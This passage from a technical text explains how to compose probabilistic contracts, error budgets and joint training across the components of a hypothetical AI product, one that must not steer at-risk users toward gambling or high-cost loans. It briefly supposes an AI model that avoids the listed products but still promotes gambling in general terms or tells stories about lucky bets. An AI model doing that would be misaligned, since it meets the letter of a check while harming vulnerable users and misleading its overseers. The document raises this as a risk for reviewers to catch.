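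The four contracts then become:

| Component | May assume | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The user has answered the question | Sets the flag for everyone who agreed, sends it only to the language model and the recommender, and keeps no other health data |
| Retriever | The list of gambling and high-cost credit products is current | Labels every page that promotes or links to a listed product |
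| Language model | The flag and labels are correct | For flagged users, uses no labelled page and suggests no listed product unless they asked about it; always states the total cost of credit they asked about |
| Recommender | The flag and the list are correct | Shows flagged users no listed product |

The retriever labels pages for all users alike, so it doesn't need the flag. That leaves one component fewer with access to sensitive information.

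In the recheck for advertisements, f means "the flag is set". The memory store ensures that if r then f, and the recommender ensures that if f then not p. Together, these guarantees imply that if r then not p, which is what the product must ensure. The same argument covers replies, with the retriever's labels as an extra step.

The recheck also shows which assumptions no component takes care of. Somebody has to keep the product list current. Somebody also has to make sure the page displays only what the language model and the recommender have just produced, because none of the four contracts would cover an old copy of an advertisement.

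Consent is harder to handle because the constraint covers everyone who has disclosed a gambling problem, but the flag covers only those who agreed to it. The constraint lets users switch the protection off, so the company can treat a clear refusal as a decision to do that. But a user who closes the window without answering has not refused, and deleting their disclosure brings back the original conflict. The company must either keep a temporary flag without consent or amend the constraint to exclude these users. There are reasonable arguments for both, but the choice should be written into the constraint, not left to a default setting that nobody reviewed.

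### What the flag costs

If only people in recovery had flags, every flag would reveal a recovery. Offering the setting to all users makes a flag less revealing. Suppose 2% of users are at risk and all of them choose it, along with 10% of everyone else, perhaps because they dislike betting ads. The chance that a flagged user is at risk is then:

```
0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10)  ≈  0.17
```

That is more than eight times the rate among all users, though far from certainty, so anyone who obtained the list of flags would learn something about the people on it.

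The flag will also be wrong for some people. A learned component has to recognise disclosures in ordinary language before the product can ask its question. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 users have disclosed a gambling problem and the component recognises 90% of them. Suppose it also makes a mistake about 1% of the others, such as a novelist with a gambler for a hero or someone worried about a brother:

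| | Sees the question | Does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed a problem | 1,800 | 200 |
| Did not | 980 | 97,020 |

About a third of the people who see the question should not have seen it. Most of them can say no, so the harm is an awkward moment and perhaps some offence. The 200 people the component misses are worse off because they get no flag, the recommender's assumption fails for them, and no later contract protects them.

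### Circular assumptions

Because replies can become memories and affect later replies, the contracts of the language model and the memory store can depend on each other. The language model's contract might guarantee that replies don't treat a user's mistaken belief as true if the stored memories don't, while the memory store's contract guarantees the same of memories if the replies don't.

These two contracts do not establish that either component is sound. Suppose the store holds a memory that the user's betting system makes money. The model endorses the system because of that memory, and the store keeps the memory because the model endorsed the system. Each contract's assumption is false, so neither component has broken its contract. The composition formula still leaves the assumption that at least one of the two components is already sound, and nothing in the pipeline ensures that.

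Putting the steps in order of time solves the problem. With M(t) for the memory store and o(t) for the reply at turn t, as before:

```
start:          M(0) is sound
language model: if M(t) is sound, then o(t) is sound
memory store:   if M(t) and o(t) are sound, then M(t+1) is sound
```

An empty store is sound, so the first reply is sound, so the next version of the store is sound, and by induction the same holds for every turn. The induction works because the model reads the store as it was before the reply, so no guarantee depends on itself. According to the 2015 slides by Benveniste and colleagues, circular reasoning was the main issue when researchers first developed formal contracts for component behaviour in the early 1990s.

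A product with existing users already has stored memories. A single old memory about a winning betting system makes the first line of the argument false, so the team has to clean the store before the argument can apply. The third line can also fail, as it did when Mem0 dropped the assistant's correction in the MIST experiments. Laying out the argument this way lets the team see that the memory store is the component to repair. Because learned components meet their guarantees only most of the time, small chances of failure add up over months of use.

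### Properties that do not survive composition

Contracts of this kind apply to properties that a single run either has or lacks, such as "this user saw no betting ad". Fairness is different because it compares how different people are treated. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not necessarily form a fair system. They focus on individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, but also find cases where measures of group fairness are misleading once components are combined.

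In a hypothetical version of the invented product, the language model and the recommender each have a safeguard, and a user comes to harm only if both fail. Each safeguard fails for 10% of at-risk users, whether they write in standard English or in a regional dialect, so each looks fair when tested separately. Among users of standard English, the failures are independent, so both safeguards fail for 1%. Among dialect users, both safeguards fail on the same unfamiliar phrases, so both fail for the same 10%. The combined system therefore fails at-risk dialect users ten times as often as at-risk users of standard English.

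Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that seem unfair can form a fair system. Suppose one safeguard fails for 5% of standard users and 20% of dialect users, and another fails for 20% of standard users and 5% of dialect users. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail for 1% of each group. A team that insisted on fairness in each component would reject this system and might accept the worse one.

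The limit of 1 in 100 sessions raises a similar difficulty because it applies to a collection of sessions. The contracts above can forbid a breach in any one session, but they cannot specify how often breaches may happen. A team needs probabilistic contracts to specify that rate.

### Contracts for learned components

A neural network rarely satisfies a useful guarantee in every run, so recent research uses contracts that hold with some probability. Three examples follow, though none involves a chat assistant with a memory store and a recommender.

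*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines mathematical proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions into one argument about a system. The researchers tried it on simplified versions of a drone and a car's emergency brakes. The car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. One contract covers accurate distance readings, another covers full braking when the car is too close, and a third covers the slowing that results. The researchers then used the proof checker Lean to prove that the contracts together imply the distance requirement. The rent-money product's original rules lacked this last step.

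The car measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the middle reading is accurate too, whatever the camera does. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. Both conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations. A proof covered those situations, so all the testing could go into the other 65%.

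After eight hours of simulation, this method showed that the car keeps its distance at least 94.59% of the time. Testing the whole system without contracts gave 91.55% with the same effort and confidence level. For the drone, which had to fly along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% with contracts and 99.61% without.

The guarantees are better, but the system is no safer than it was before. They also rest on assumptions that the researchers did not test, including the manufacturers' guarantees. The camera was supposed to be the learned component, but the simulation replaced it with the true distance plus a little random noise. The study therefore supports the method of combining evidence, but provides little evidence about how hard it is to obtain evidence about a real neural network.

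Vin and colleagues proved that a simple filter placed after the car's ordinary throttle controller always brakes when the readings show that the car is too close, without trying to prove anything about the controller itself. This part of the method would transfer well to the invented product, which could follow its recommender with a fixed rule that removes every listed product for flagged users. A team can prove that such a rule works without understanding the ranking, and then concentrate its tests on the language model and the component that recognises disclosures. When the model supplier issues an update, only the evidence about the language model needs renewing.

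*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to language-model agents. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit three residents and bring water if needed. One layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules, another checks whether current conditions allow it, and the last controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. This is a position paper with illustrative numbers, and it does not verify a working system.

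Its main argument is that no single check is enough, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. This is also true of the invented product, where the recommender chooses an advertisement after the language model has written its reply, so no check on the reply can cover the advertisement. The claim that three layers are the minimum is less relevant, since it depends on an agent that acts in the physical world.

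Bensalem and colleagues also identify problems that the rent-money product would face. If one language model does the work of several layers, a single misunderstanding can make them all fail. In the product, this could happen if the same model recognised disclosures and wrote the replies. A guarantee also fails completely if one of its assumptions is slightly false. The researchers propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually instead, but these require measuring how far apart two meanings are, and nobody has a suitable measure for the output of language models.

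*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) comes closest to contracts for components that learn. In one of its grid-based games, a knight, a king and a rook press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each contract covers part of the task and sets a time limit and a required chance of success. Any piece that meets a contract can take over that part without changes to the others. When the king succeeded at one plate only 1% of the time, the algorithm switched the team to another route.

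In three further games, with five training runs each, the trained teams completed every final test. Klukas and Neary prove that components that satisfy their contracts still satisfy them when combined, but they only estimate whether each trained component satisfies its contract. The agents learned by filling in tables of values for small grids, which is much simpler than training a language model.

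The proof also assumes that agents act one at a time and that idle agents do not interfere with the active one. It therefore does not cover most of the failures that matter in the rent-money example, where stored memories and past taps affect later sessions.

### Guarantees about what a program can observe

A critic could object that contracts work well for lists of products but don't stop the system from steering people toward harm, which was the purpose of the constraint, because no formula captures steering. For example, the assistant might tell the user a warm story about someone who paid off their debts with one lucky bet. The story names no product and links to nothing, so a program that checks for listed products would find no breach.

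This limits what contracts can guarantee, but a partial guarantee is still useful. A program can observe the category of an advertisement, the destination of a link, the interest rate on a loan and whether a flag was present. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) take this approach with AI agents. They write contracts only about events that a program can check, and they separate failed assumptions from broken guarantees. Suppose that 60 of every 100 breaches in the invented product come from advertisements, 25 from links and 15 from the wording of replies. Contracts on advertisements and links could prevent up to 85 of them, and human reviewers could then focus on wording.

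The company risks treating the part it can check as the whole constraint. A language model trained to avoid listed products might learn to promote gambling in general terms. The team should describe its result as "no listed product appears" and let the two reviewers who judge a sample of sessions decide whether the model is steering users. If the reviewers keep finding stories about lucky bets, the team can prohibit such stories in the language model's contract, with a measured failure rate instead of a proof.

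## Calculating what component guarantees say about the whole

Once the team has measured each contract's failure rate, it has to work out what those rates imply for the whole product. The calculation depends on how the components are arranged, because some breaches happen when any one component fails and others only when several fail at once. Failures that coincide don't weaken the guarantee in the first case, but they can invalidate it in the second.

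### When every contract must hold

The constraint allows breaches in fewer than 1 in 100 sessions of at-risk users. Suppose the team divides that 1% among the four components, with the largest share for the one it expects to be hardest to improve:

| Component | Allowed failure rate | Failures in 2,000 at-risk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | 0.4% | 8 |
| Retriever | 0.2% | 4 |
| Language model | 0.2% | 4 |
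| Recommender | 0.2% | 4 |
| Total | 1.0% | 20 |

If every component stays within its allowance, at most 20 of the 2,000 sessions contain a failure. The number reaches 20 only if no two failures fall in the same session. This is the union bound:

```
P( some contract fails )   ≤  0.004 + 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.002  =  0.01
P( every contract holds )  ≥  0.99
```

(Since the constraint says "fewer than", at least one component has to stay slightly under its share.)

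The bound does not assume that failures are independent. If they were, the team could multiply the success rates instead, which gives 0.996 × 0.998³, or about 99.004%. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, Delahaye and Caillaud (2008) prove that success rates multiply when contracts compose, but their proof requires the components to have separate random inputs, and all four components in the invented product read the same user's message. Multiplying would improve the guarantee by less than 0.004 percentage points, so the team has little reason to rely on it.

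Earlier systems have used the same addition. *TRAQ* (2023), for example, adds a retriever's error budget to a language model's. The bound can also be close to the actual rate. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a system that returns one set of passages supporting a claim and another contradicting it. Each set had at least a 95% chance of containing a valid passage, so the union bound guaranteed that both would do so at least 90% of the time. In practice, both did so 92.1% of the time. Almost all of the difference arose because each set contained a valid passage 96.0% of the time, and the union bound gives 92.0% when calculated from those rates.

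The allowances can be added together only if they all refer to the same sessions. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an error budget among language models arranged in sequence, where each model answers a question if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to the next. In the paper's illustration, one model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate is 20%, but it uses only 2 percentage points of a budget that covers all 100 questions. In the rent-money product, every team has to report its failures as a share of at-risk users' sessions, not of all sessions.

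On three benchmarks, Sun and colleagues got 11% to 47% more accuracy per unit of computation by dividing the error budget according to how much computation each component uses instead of equally. But they compared methods at a total error budget of 45%, so the experiments are weak evidence of how hard it is to certify a budget of 1%.

Allowances must also cover repeated use. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a simple method that divides one allowance equally among three components and every future time step. If the rent-money product had to keep each flagged user's chance of any breach in 30 sessions below 1%, an equal split would allow each of its four components a failure probability of 0.01 / (4 × 30) per session, or one failure in 12,000 sessions.

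The actual constraint is less strict, but meeting its per-session limit still doesn't guarantee meeting its per-person limit. With 30 sessions in 90 days and a breach rate of 1%, the average at-risk user has 0.3 breaches. If breaches came in pairs, 15% of these users would have two, three times what the fourth clause allows. To guarantee that clause from session rates alone, the team would need to reduce the breach rate to a third of 1%; otherwise it has to measure how breaches cluster.

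### Breaches that break no contract

The union bound limits contract failures. It limits breaches of the constraint only if every breach involves the failure of some contract, which is what the refinement check in the previous section was meant to establish. Without that condition, the calculation needs another term:

```
P( breach )  ≤  P( some contract fails )
                + P( breach while every contract holds )
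```

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It treats the two terms separately because a system can meet every claim made for it and still cause harm.

In the rent-money product, the second term could be large. The component that recognises disclosures still misses 10% of them, and those users get no flag. This breaks no contract, because the memory store's covers only users who have answered the question about protection. If 1 in 20 of these users' sessions is in breach, as in the original product, and they use it as often as other at-risk users, the extra term is:

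```
0.10 × 0.05  =  0.005
```

That is half of the total allowance. The guarantee for the whole product falls from 99% to 98.5%, which is too low to meet the constraint, even though no contract is broken.

Giving the recogniser its own contract would make these misses count as failures. But adding its 10% failure rate to the sum would give a useless bound of 11%, because most misses do not lead to a breach in any given session. It is better to multiply the miss rate by the chance that a miss leads to a breach, as above. Srivastava also separates a failure from the harm that may follow it. The chance that a miss leads to a breach is hard to measure because the product has no record of which users it has missed, but the team could create test accounts and use them to disclose a problem in unusual words.

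The assumptions that no component covers, such as an up-to-date product list and no old copies of advertisements on the page, need their own entries in the budget. *R-BED* requires a team to record any remaining risk as an upper bound or as unknown, never as zero by default. Nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions, but this rule is easy to follow and would have exposed the gap.

### Two checks that miss the same cases

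The team might try to catch more disclosures by having a second language model read every message, so that a disclosure goes unnoticed only if both models miss it. Suppose the team has improved the first model so that it misses 5% of disclosures, and the second also misses 5%. If the misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of disclosures get past both.

Now suppose that both miss in 90% of the cases in which either does. If *x* is the rate at which both miss, the rate at which at least one misses is 0.05 + 0.05 − *x*, so:

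```
x / (0.10 − x)  =  0.9
x               =  0.09 / 1.9  ≈  0.047
```

The joint miss rate is about 4.7%, some 19 times what it would be if the checks were independent. Out of 2,000 disclosures, one check would miss 100 and two independent checks would both miss 5. These two would both miss about 95, so the second model would catch only about 5 of the disclosures the first one missed.

The individual miss rates do not determine which of these figures is right. They show only that the joint rate is between zero and 5%. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

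```
max( 0, p1 + p2 − 1 )  ≤  P( both miss )  ≤  min( p1, p2 )
```

When every contract must hold and the retriever and the recommender fail in the same sessions, fewer sessions contain a failure, so the union bound overestimates the overall failure rate. With redundant checks, this overlap instead removes the benefit of having more than one check.

### How often two copies of a model fail together

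Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether AI agents' failures are independent. Their contracts contain hard rules, which an agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract if each of these statements is true with probability at least *p*:

- The agent follows every hard rule throughout the session.
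- Whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, it recovers to at least 1 − δ within *k* steps.

For example, suppose the language model has ten soft rules about tone and clarity, with *p* = 0.998, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 2. It must then break no hard rule in at least 99.8% of sessions. In at least 99.8%, it must also recover within two steps whenever it follows fewer than nine soft rules. A ban on promoting gambling to flagged users should be a hard rule, because a later reply cannot undo the effect of an advertisement. Here δ is a tolerance, although Bensalem and colleagues say it sets a level of statistical confidence.

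The main experiment covered 18,000 retail and financial tasks, which the researchers call missions. They included applying a refund policy and checking a transaction against a limit. One agent worked on each task and handed its output to a second, and ordinary code scored whether each had followed its hard rules. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second used the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor, or one from Google, for 6,000 tasks each:

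| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, where either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first does not. If the agents fail independently, the ratio is 1. If two copies of one model failed independently, both would be expected to fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

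Changing the second agent's model significantly reduced the association, both here and in two other arrangements of agents. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference, although the researchers had predicted it would help. The overlap was lower for the same-vendor pair, but that comparison is misleading because Ministral failed many tasks that Mistral Small got right. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences, and the gap between 131 and 107 was not statistically significant. The study tested only one model swap of each kind, so it cannot show that the choice of vendor never matters.

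In a handoff, a bad output from the first agent can also cause the second to fail. This probably explains part of the overlap, but not all of it, because copies of one model also failed together when they worked separately. The replacement models differed in ability as well as in training, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of having different blind spots from the effect of being better or worse at the tasks.

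None of the tasks measured user welfare. The agents also failed far more often than a welfare check should, and the overlap depends on the failure rates. In a smaller comparison, a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, failed on 1.7% of 1,901 tasks and the second agent failed on 5.9%. Both failed on only 29% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If two checks each missed 5% and had the same 29% overlap, their joint miss rate would be 2.2%, less than half the 4.7% calculated above.

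Independence was still a poor approximation despite the lower overlap. Both agents failed on 33 of those tasks, or 1.7%, which is about 17 times the roughly 0.1% that independence predicts. The joint rate was at the upper Fréchet bound, since the first agent never failed alone. A team that multiplied the two rates would have badly underestimated joint failures, even with a strong model from another vendor.

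### Choosing a second check

Other studies also find that models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different developers makes their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs when 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Sharing a developer may be a poor measure of similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)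 estimated similarity from the outputs of 38 models and found that these estimates predicted which models would fail together.

Lower correlation may matter less than accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two, where ρ is the correlation between the errors:

```
P( both wrong )  =  p1·p2  +  ρ · √( p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2) )
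```

One study tested pairs of open-weight models on the same true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

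For two checks that each miss 5% of disclosures, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 2.0% at a correlation of 0.36 and 1.5% at 0.26. Halving each check's miss rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the joint rate to 0.9%. The team may therefore gain more from improving the first check than from finding a second check whose misses are less correlated with it.

Adding models and taking a majority vote can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

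The disclosure check has an advantage here because the product can show its question whenever any model flags a possible disclosure. This catches more at-risk users but produces more false alarms. If each of two checks wrongly flags 1% of the 98,000 users who have disclosed nothing, up to 1,960 of them will see the question unnecessarily.

### From measured overlaps to a guaranteed floor

If a team cannot assume independence, it needs a lower limit on how often all the components succeed. The Fréchet bounds provide one from the individual success rates. For *m* components with success rates p1 to pm:

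```
max( 0, p1 + … + pm − (m − 1) )  ≤  P( all succeed )  ≤  smallest p
```

For the four contracts in the rent-money example, the lower limit is 3.99 − 3, or 99%, the same as the union bound. For four components that each succeed 75% of the time, it is 3 − 3, or zero, because each component fails in a quarter of sessions, and if those quarters do not overlap, every session contains a failure. If the components succeeded or failed independently, all four would succeed in 32% of sessions. The individual rates alone allow the share of sessions in which all four succeed to be anywhere from zero to 75%.

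Measuring components together can rule out the worst cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, for which the individual rates again guarantee nothing. Suppose tests show that each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The first component's successes then overlap with the second's in 46.5% of sessions and with the third's in another 46.5%, but there are only 60% to share. At least 33% must therefore belong to both overlaps:

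```
0.465 + 0.465 − 0.60  =  0.33
```

For larger systems, a computer can do the same calculation by linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity within a set of limits. Four components have 16 combinations of success and failure. The program finds probabilities for these combinations that fit the measurements and make it as unlikely as possible that all four components succeed.

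The researchers applied this to four copies of one model on 717 tasks. The success rates of single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four would succeed on at least 24.55% of the tasks. Adding the rates at which groups of three succeeded together raised this floor to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded on 53.28%.

Most of the remaining gap comes from allowing for sampling error. If the measured rates had been exact, the pairs alone would have placed the answer between 0.508 and 0.557. If a team can run all four components on the same tasks, it is simpler to count how often they all succeed, which would give a floor of about 0.50 for these 717 tasks. The method is more useful when the team can test components in twos or threes but not all together, perhaps because different companies control them.

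Replacing the missing measurements with a standard statistical model of how failures are related can produce misleading guarantees. In a simulation with three components, the chosen model matched every individual and pairwise rate but gave a 39% chance that all three succeed, when the true figure was 33%. With 250 simulated tasks, its supposed 95% lower limit was correct in 72 of 200 runs. With 2,000 tasks, it was correct in only two, because the extra data moved the limit closer to the model's wrong estimate.

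### Allowances that add up

Some limits apply to a quantity, such as the number of times the product interrupts someone. Suppose a user should receive at most five unrequested prompts a day, whether they are reminders from the assistant or suggestions from the recommender. If each team sets its own cap at five, both can comply while the user receives ten. The two components need a shared budget:

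```
assistant's prompts + recommender's prompts  ≤  5 a day
```

This guarantee involves no probabilities, so correlated failures do not affect it.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the same rule to the computing resources used by groups of AI agents. A coordinator divides the total equally, by expected need, or by negotiation, and usually keeps 10% to 15% in reserve. Agents that finish under budget return what is left to a shared pool. For the five daily prompts, the product might give two to each component and keep one in reserve, perhaps for the question about gambling protection. Without that reserve, a busy day of suggestions could use up the allowance before the product asked the question.

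In a test of 50 research tasks, the budgets the coordinator assigned never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (fragments of text) used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The system receives the token count for a language model call only after the call ends, so it can block the agent's next call but cannot prevent a single call from exceeding the budget.

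Prompts to a user are easier to control because it is clear before a message is sent that it will count as a prompt. But both components must reserve a place in a shared count before sending anything. If both read a count of four at the same moment and each then sends a prompt, the user receives six in total.

Differential privacy is the established precedent for adding up limits on harm in this way. It limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised calculation meets the standard at level ε if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. For two calculations on the same data, the factors multiply, so the privacy losses add:

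```
e^ε1 × e^ε2  =  e^(ε1 + ε2)
```

An organisation can therefore set a total limit of ε = 1 and let two teams use 0.5 each. This limit holds even if the second team chooses its calculation after seeing the first result. Neither team has to know what the other plans to publish, but both have to count their use against the same total.

Welfare has no equivalent theorem. Prompt counts add up exactly, but the total harm may not equal the sum of the harm from each prompt. A loan offer in the morning and a betting offer in the evening could do more damage together than the two would separately, because the loan supplies the money for the bet. The team could give more weight to a second money-related prompt on the same day, but it would have to choose that weight by judgment and check it against the losses and debts that at-risk users later report.

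## Training components toward the shared constraint

The contracts give each learned component a failure rate to stay under, but a team still has to train the components to meet it. The team can train them together by scoring complete runs of the product, or train each one separately on a local target that is meant to rise and fall with the whole product's result. Training them together captures interactions directly, but it requires access to every component and many full runs. Training on local targets takes fewer resources, as long as the targets track the whole product's result.

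### One price for harm

Both approaches need a score that combines usefulness with harm. The standard one is called a Lagrangian:

```
maximise    U − λ (H − d)
```

U is the product's total usefulness, H is the total harm, d is the limit on harm, and λ (lambda) is a price for each unit of harm. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the usual rule for setting the price. After each round of training, λ rises if harm is over the limit and falls if it is under, but never below zero:

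```
λ  ←  max( 0,  λ + η (H − d) )        η = size of the adjustment
```

All the components use the same λ, so the cheapest reductions in harm happen first. Suppose the rent-money product has 29 breaches per 1,000 sessions of at-risk users, against a limit of 10, and each team has one change it could make:

| Change | Usefulness lost | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender drops betting ads | 3 | 12 |
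| Language model ignores lenders' pages | 4 | 8 |
| Memory store deletes every fact about sport | 10 | 5 |

λ starts at zero and η is 0.05, so the first adjustment raises λ to 0.95. At that value, the first two changes are worth making but the third is not. Breaches fall to 9, and usefulness drops by 7 points. If each team had its own λ, the memory team might delete the facts about sport while the recommender kept showing betting ads.

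The penalty weight λ then starts to fall because harm is below the limit. After ten more rounds it is 0.45, the language model's change no longer improves its training score, and the lenders' pages come back. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in recommenders, where harmful content attracts engagement immediately but causes damage later. Penalties suppress the content temporarily, but the same harm can recur when they fade. The paper proposes keeping a lasting record of past harm that restricts what the system can show. A simpler precaution for the rent-money product is to stop training at a version that meets the limit and release that version.

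*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that a single λ limits only the total risk across all situations and guarantees nothing about any particular one. The constraint already counts only at-risk users' sessions, but its limit on repeated breaches per person needs a second λ, which all the components would also share.

### Harm that separate tuning cannot find

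Let *x* be the share of a user's betting interest that the memory store passes on, and let *y* be how heavily the recommender relies on what it receives, both from 0 to 1. Suppose harm = *x*·*y*.

| Test | *x* | *y* | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store, with a recommender that ignores stored facts | anything | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender, with new accounts that have no memories | 0 | anything | 0 |
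| Assembled product | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each team finds no harm at any setting, so no value of λ would make it choose less personalisation. If more personalisation is more useful, both teams choose 1, and the product does the maximum possible harm.

Testing each component with the other at its real setting would expose the problem. If the memory store is already set to 1, harm equals *y*, and the recommender team sees all of it. But then whichever team tunes last has to make the whole sacrifice.

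Having both teams cut back equally can reduce usefulness more than having one team make the whole cut. Suppose the teams control *x* and *y* respectively, usefulness is *x* + *y*, harm is *xy*, and the limit on harm is 0.1. If both start at 1 and cut back equally, each ends up at about 0.32, and total usefulness is about 0.63. If one stays at 1 and the other drops to 0.1, harm is the same but usefulness is 1.1.

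Zheng and colleagues found a physical example of this. Three robots carry a package toward an obstacle, and one has to push sideways while the other two keep going. Penalizing all three equally for a collision gives them conflicting corrections, and they get stuck. The researchers instead divide the penalty according to how much a small change in each robot's action would have affected the breach, while λ still follows the undivided total. In the betting example, at *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.3, a small change in *y* affects harm three times as much as the same change in *x*, so the recommender would receive 75% of the penalty.

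With one obstacle, the robots delivered the package without a collision in 35.6% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the best alternative. With three obstacles, the rates fell to 3.5% and 2.2%. The method calculates influence by tracing effects through simulated physics. Nobody has an equally good model of how a person responds to an advertisement, so a product team would have to estimate influence by changing one component slightly and running everything again.

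### SysDPO: learning from whole runs

A neural network learns by tracing an error back through the calculation that produced it. When one component passes plain text to another, the error can't be traced back through the text to the first component. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) get around this with SysDPO, described in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*. SysDPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely.

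Their motivating case is a request for three pictures of a cat getting angrier. GPT-4 wrote captions describing an increasingly angry cat, and the image generator DALL-E followed each caption accurately, yet in one run the pictures showed no clear progression. Judging the captions and pictures separately would not have revealed the fault.

SysDPO draws the pipeline as a directed graph, in which each output depends only on the outputs that feed into it. The probability of a complete run is then a product with one factor per component. For the rent-money product, with message *i*, memories *m*, documents *d*, reply *o* and advertisement *a*, and with the click history left out:

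```
p(run | i)  =  p(m | i) · p(d | i, m) · p(o | i, m, d) · p(a | i, o, m)
```

Someone then compares two complete runs for the same message, and training minimises this loss:

```
                        p_new(better run)            p_new(worse run)
loss = −log σ( β · [ log ----------------- − log ---------------- ] )
                        p_old(better run)            p_old(worse run)
```

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the trained components stay to the originals. Suppose the better run shows no betting app, and training makes that run's memory step 1.2 times as likely and its advertising step twice as likely, while the same steps in the worse run become 0.8 and 0.5 times as likely. Multiplying the changes within each run gives ratios of 2.4 and 0.4, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. A single judgment about the whole run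 therefore adjusts both components, without anyone having to identify which one caused the difference.

SysDPO has two variants. SysDPO-Direct needs a record of everything the components passed to each other in each run, while SysDPO-Sampling needs only the request and the two final outputs. SysDPO-Sampling generates a few likely and distinct intermediate outputs, adds up their probabilities, and repeats this after every update. Two samples worked about as well as four.

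Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO-Direct makes the system's probabilities match people's preferences, but only under idealised conditions. The preference data must be unlimited and fit a standard model of choice. The original components must give all outputs equal probability, which real components never do. Every combination of intermediate and final outputs must also have some chance of appearing in the data. This last condition matters most for the betting example, because data collected while the recommender ignored memories (*y* = 0) would contain no harmful runs to learn from.

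The researchers tested the Direct variant on a language model that writes captions for an image generator. An automated scorer checked whether three images came out in the requested order:

| What they trained | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both | 73% |

Most of the gain came from the language model, and joint training added another eight points. Taking the best of four attempts by the untrained system gave 67%, although the best attempt was chosen with the same scorer used in the test.

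In the second experiment, one small language model drafted an answer and another refined it. An AI judge preferred the refined answer to the dataset's preferred answer 12.8% of the time before training, 16.6% after separate training, and 19.8% after joint training. The test had 193 questions, so joint training's advantage over separate training was about six answers, which is weak evidence. However, the two models had very similar jobs, and separate training should do worse when the jobs differ more.

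SysDPO does not cover feedback loops, such as replies that become memories. Wang and colleagues leave these to future work, though a team could treat several turns as one long graph. The loss also contains no limit on harm. It makes better runs more likely but does not aim for a particular breach rate. To target one, the team would have to rank runs by usefulness minus λ times harm and keep adjusting λ.

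### Optimas: local targets that track the whole

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a separate reward for each component. If a reward scores one output of its component above another, the higher-scoring output must lead, on average, to at least as good a result for the whole system.

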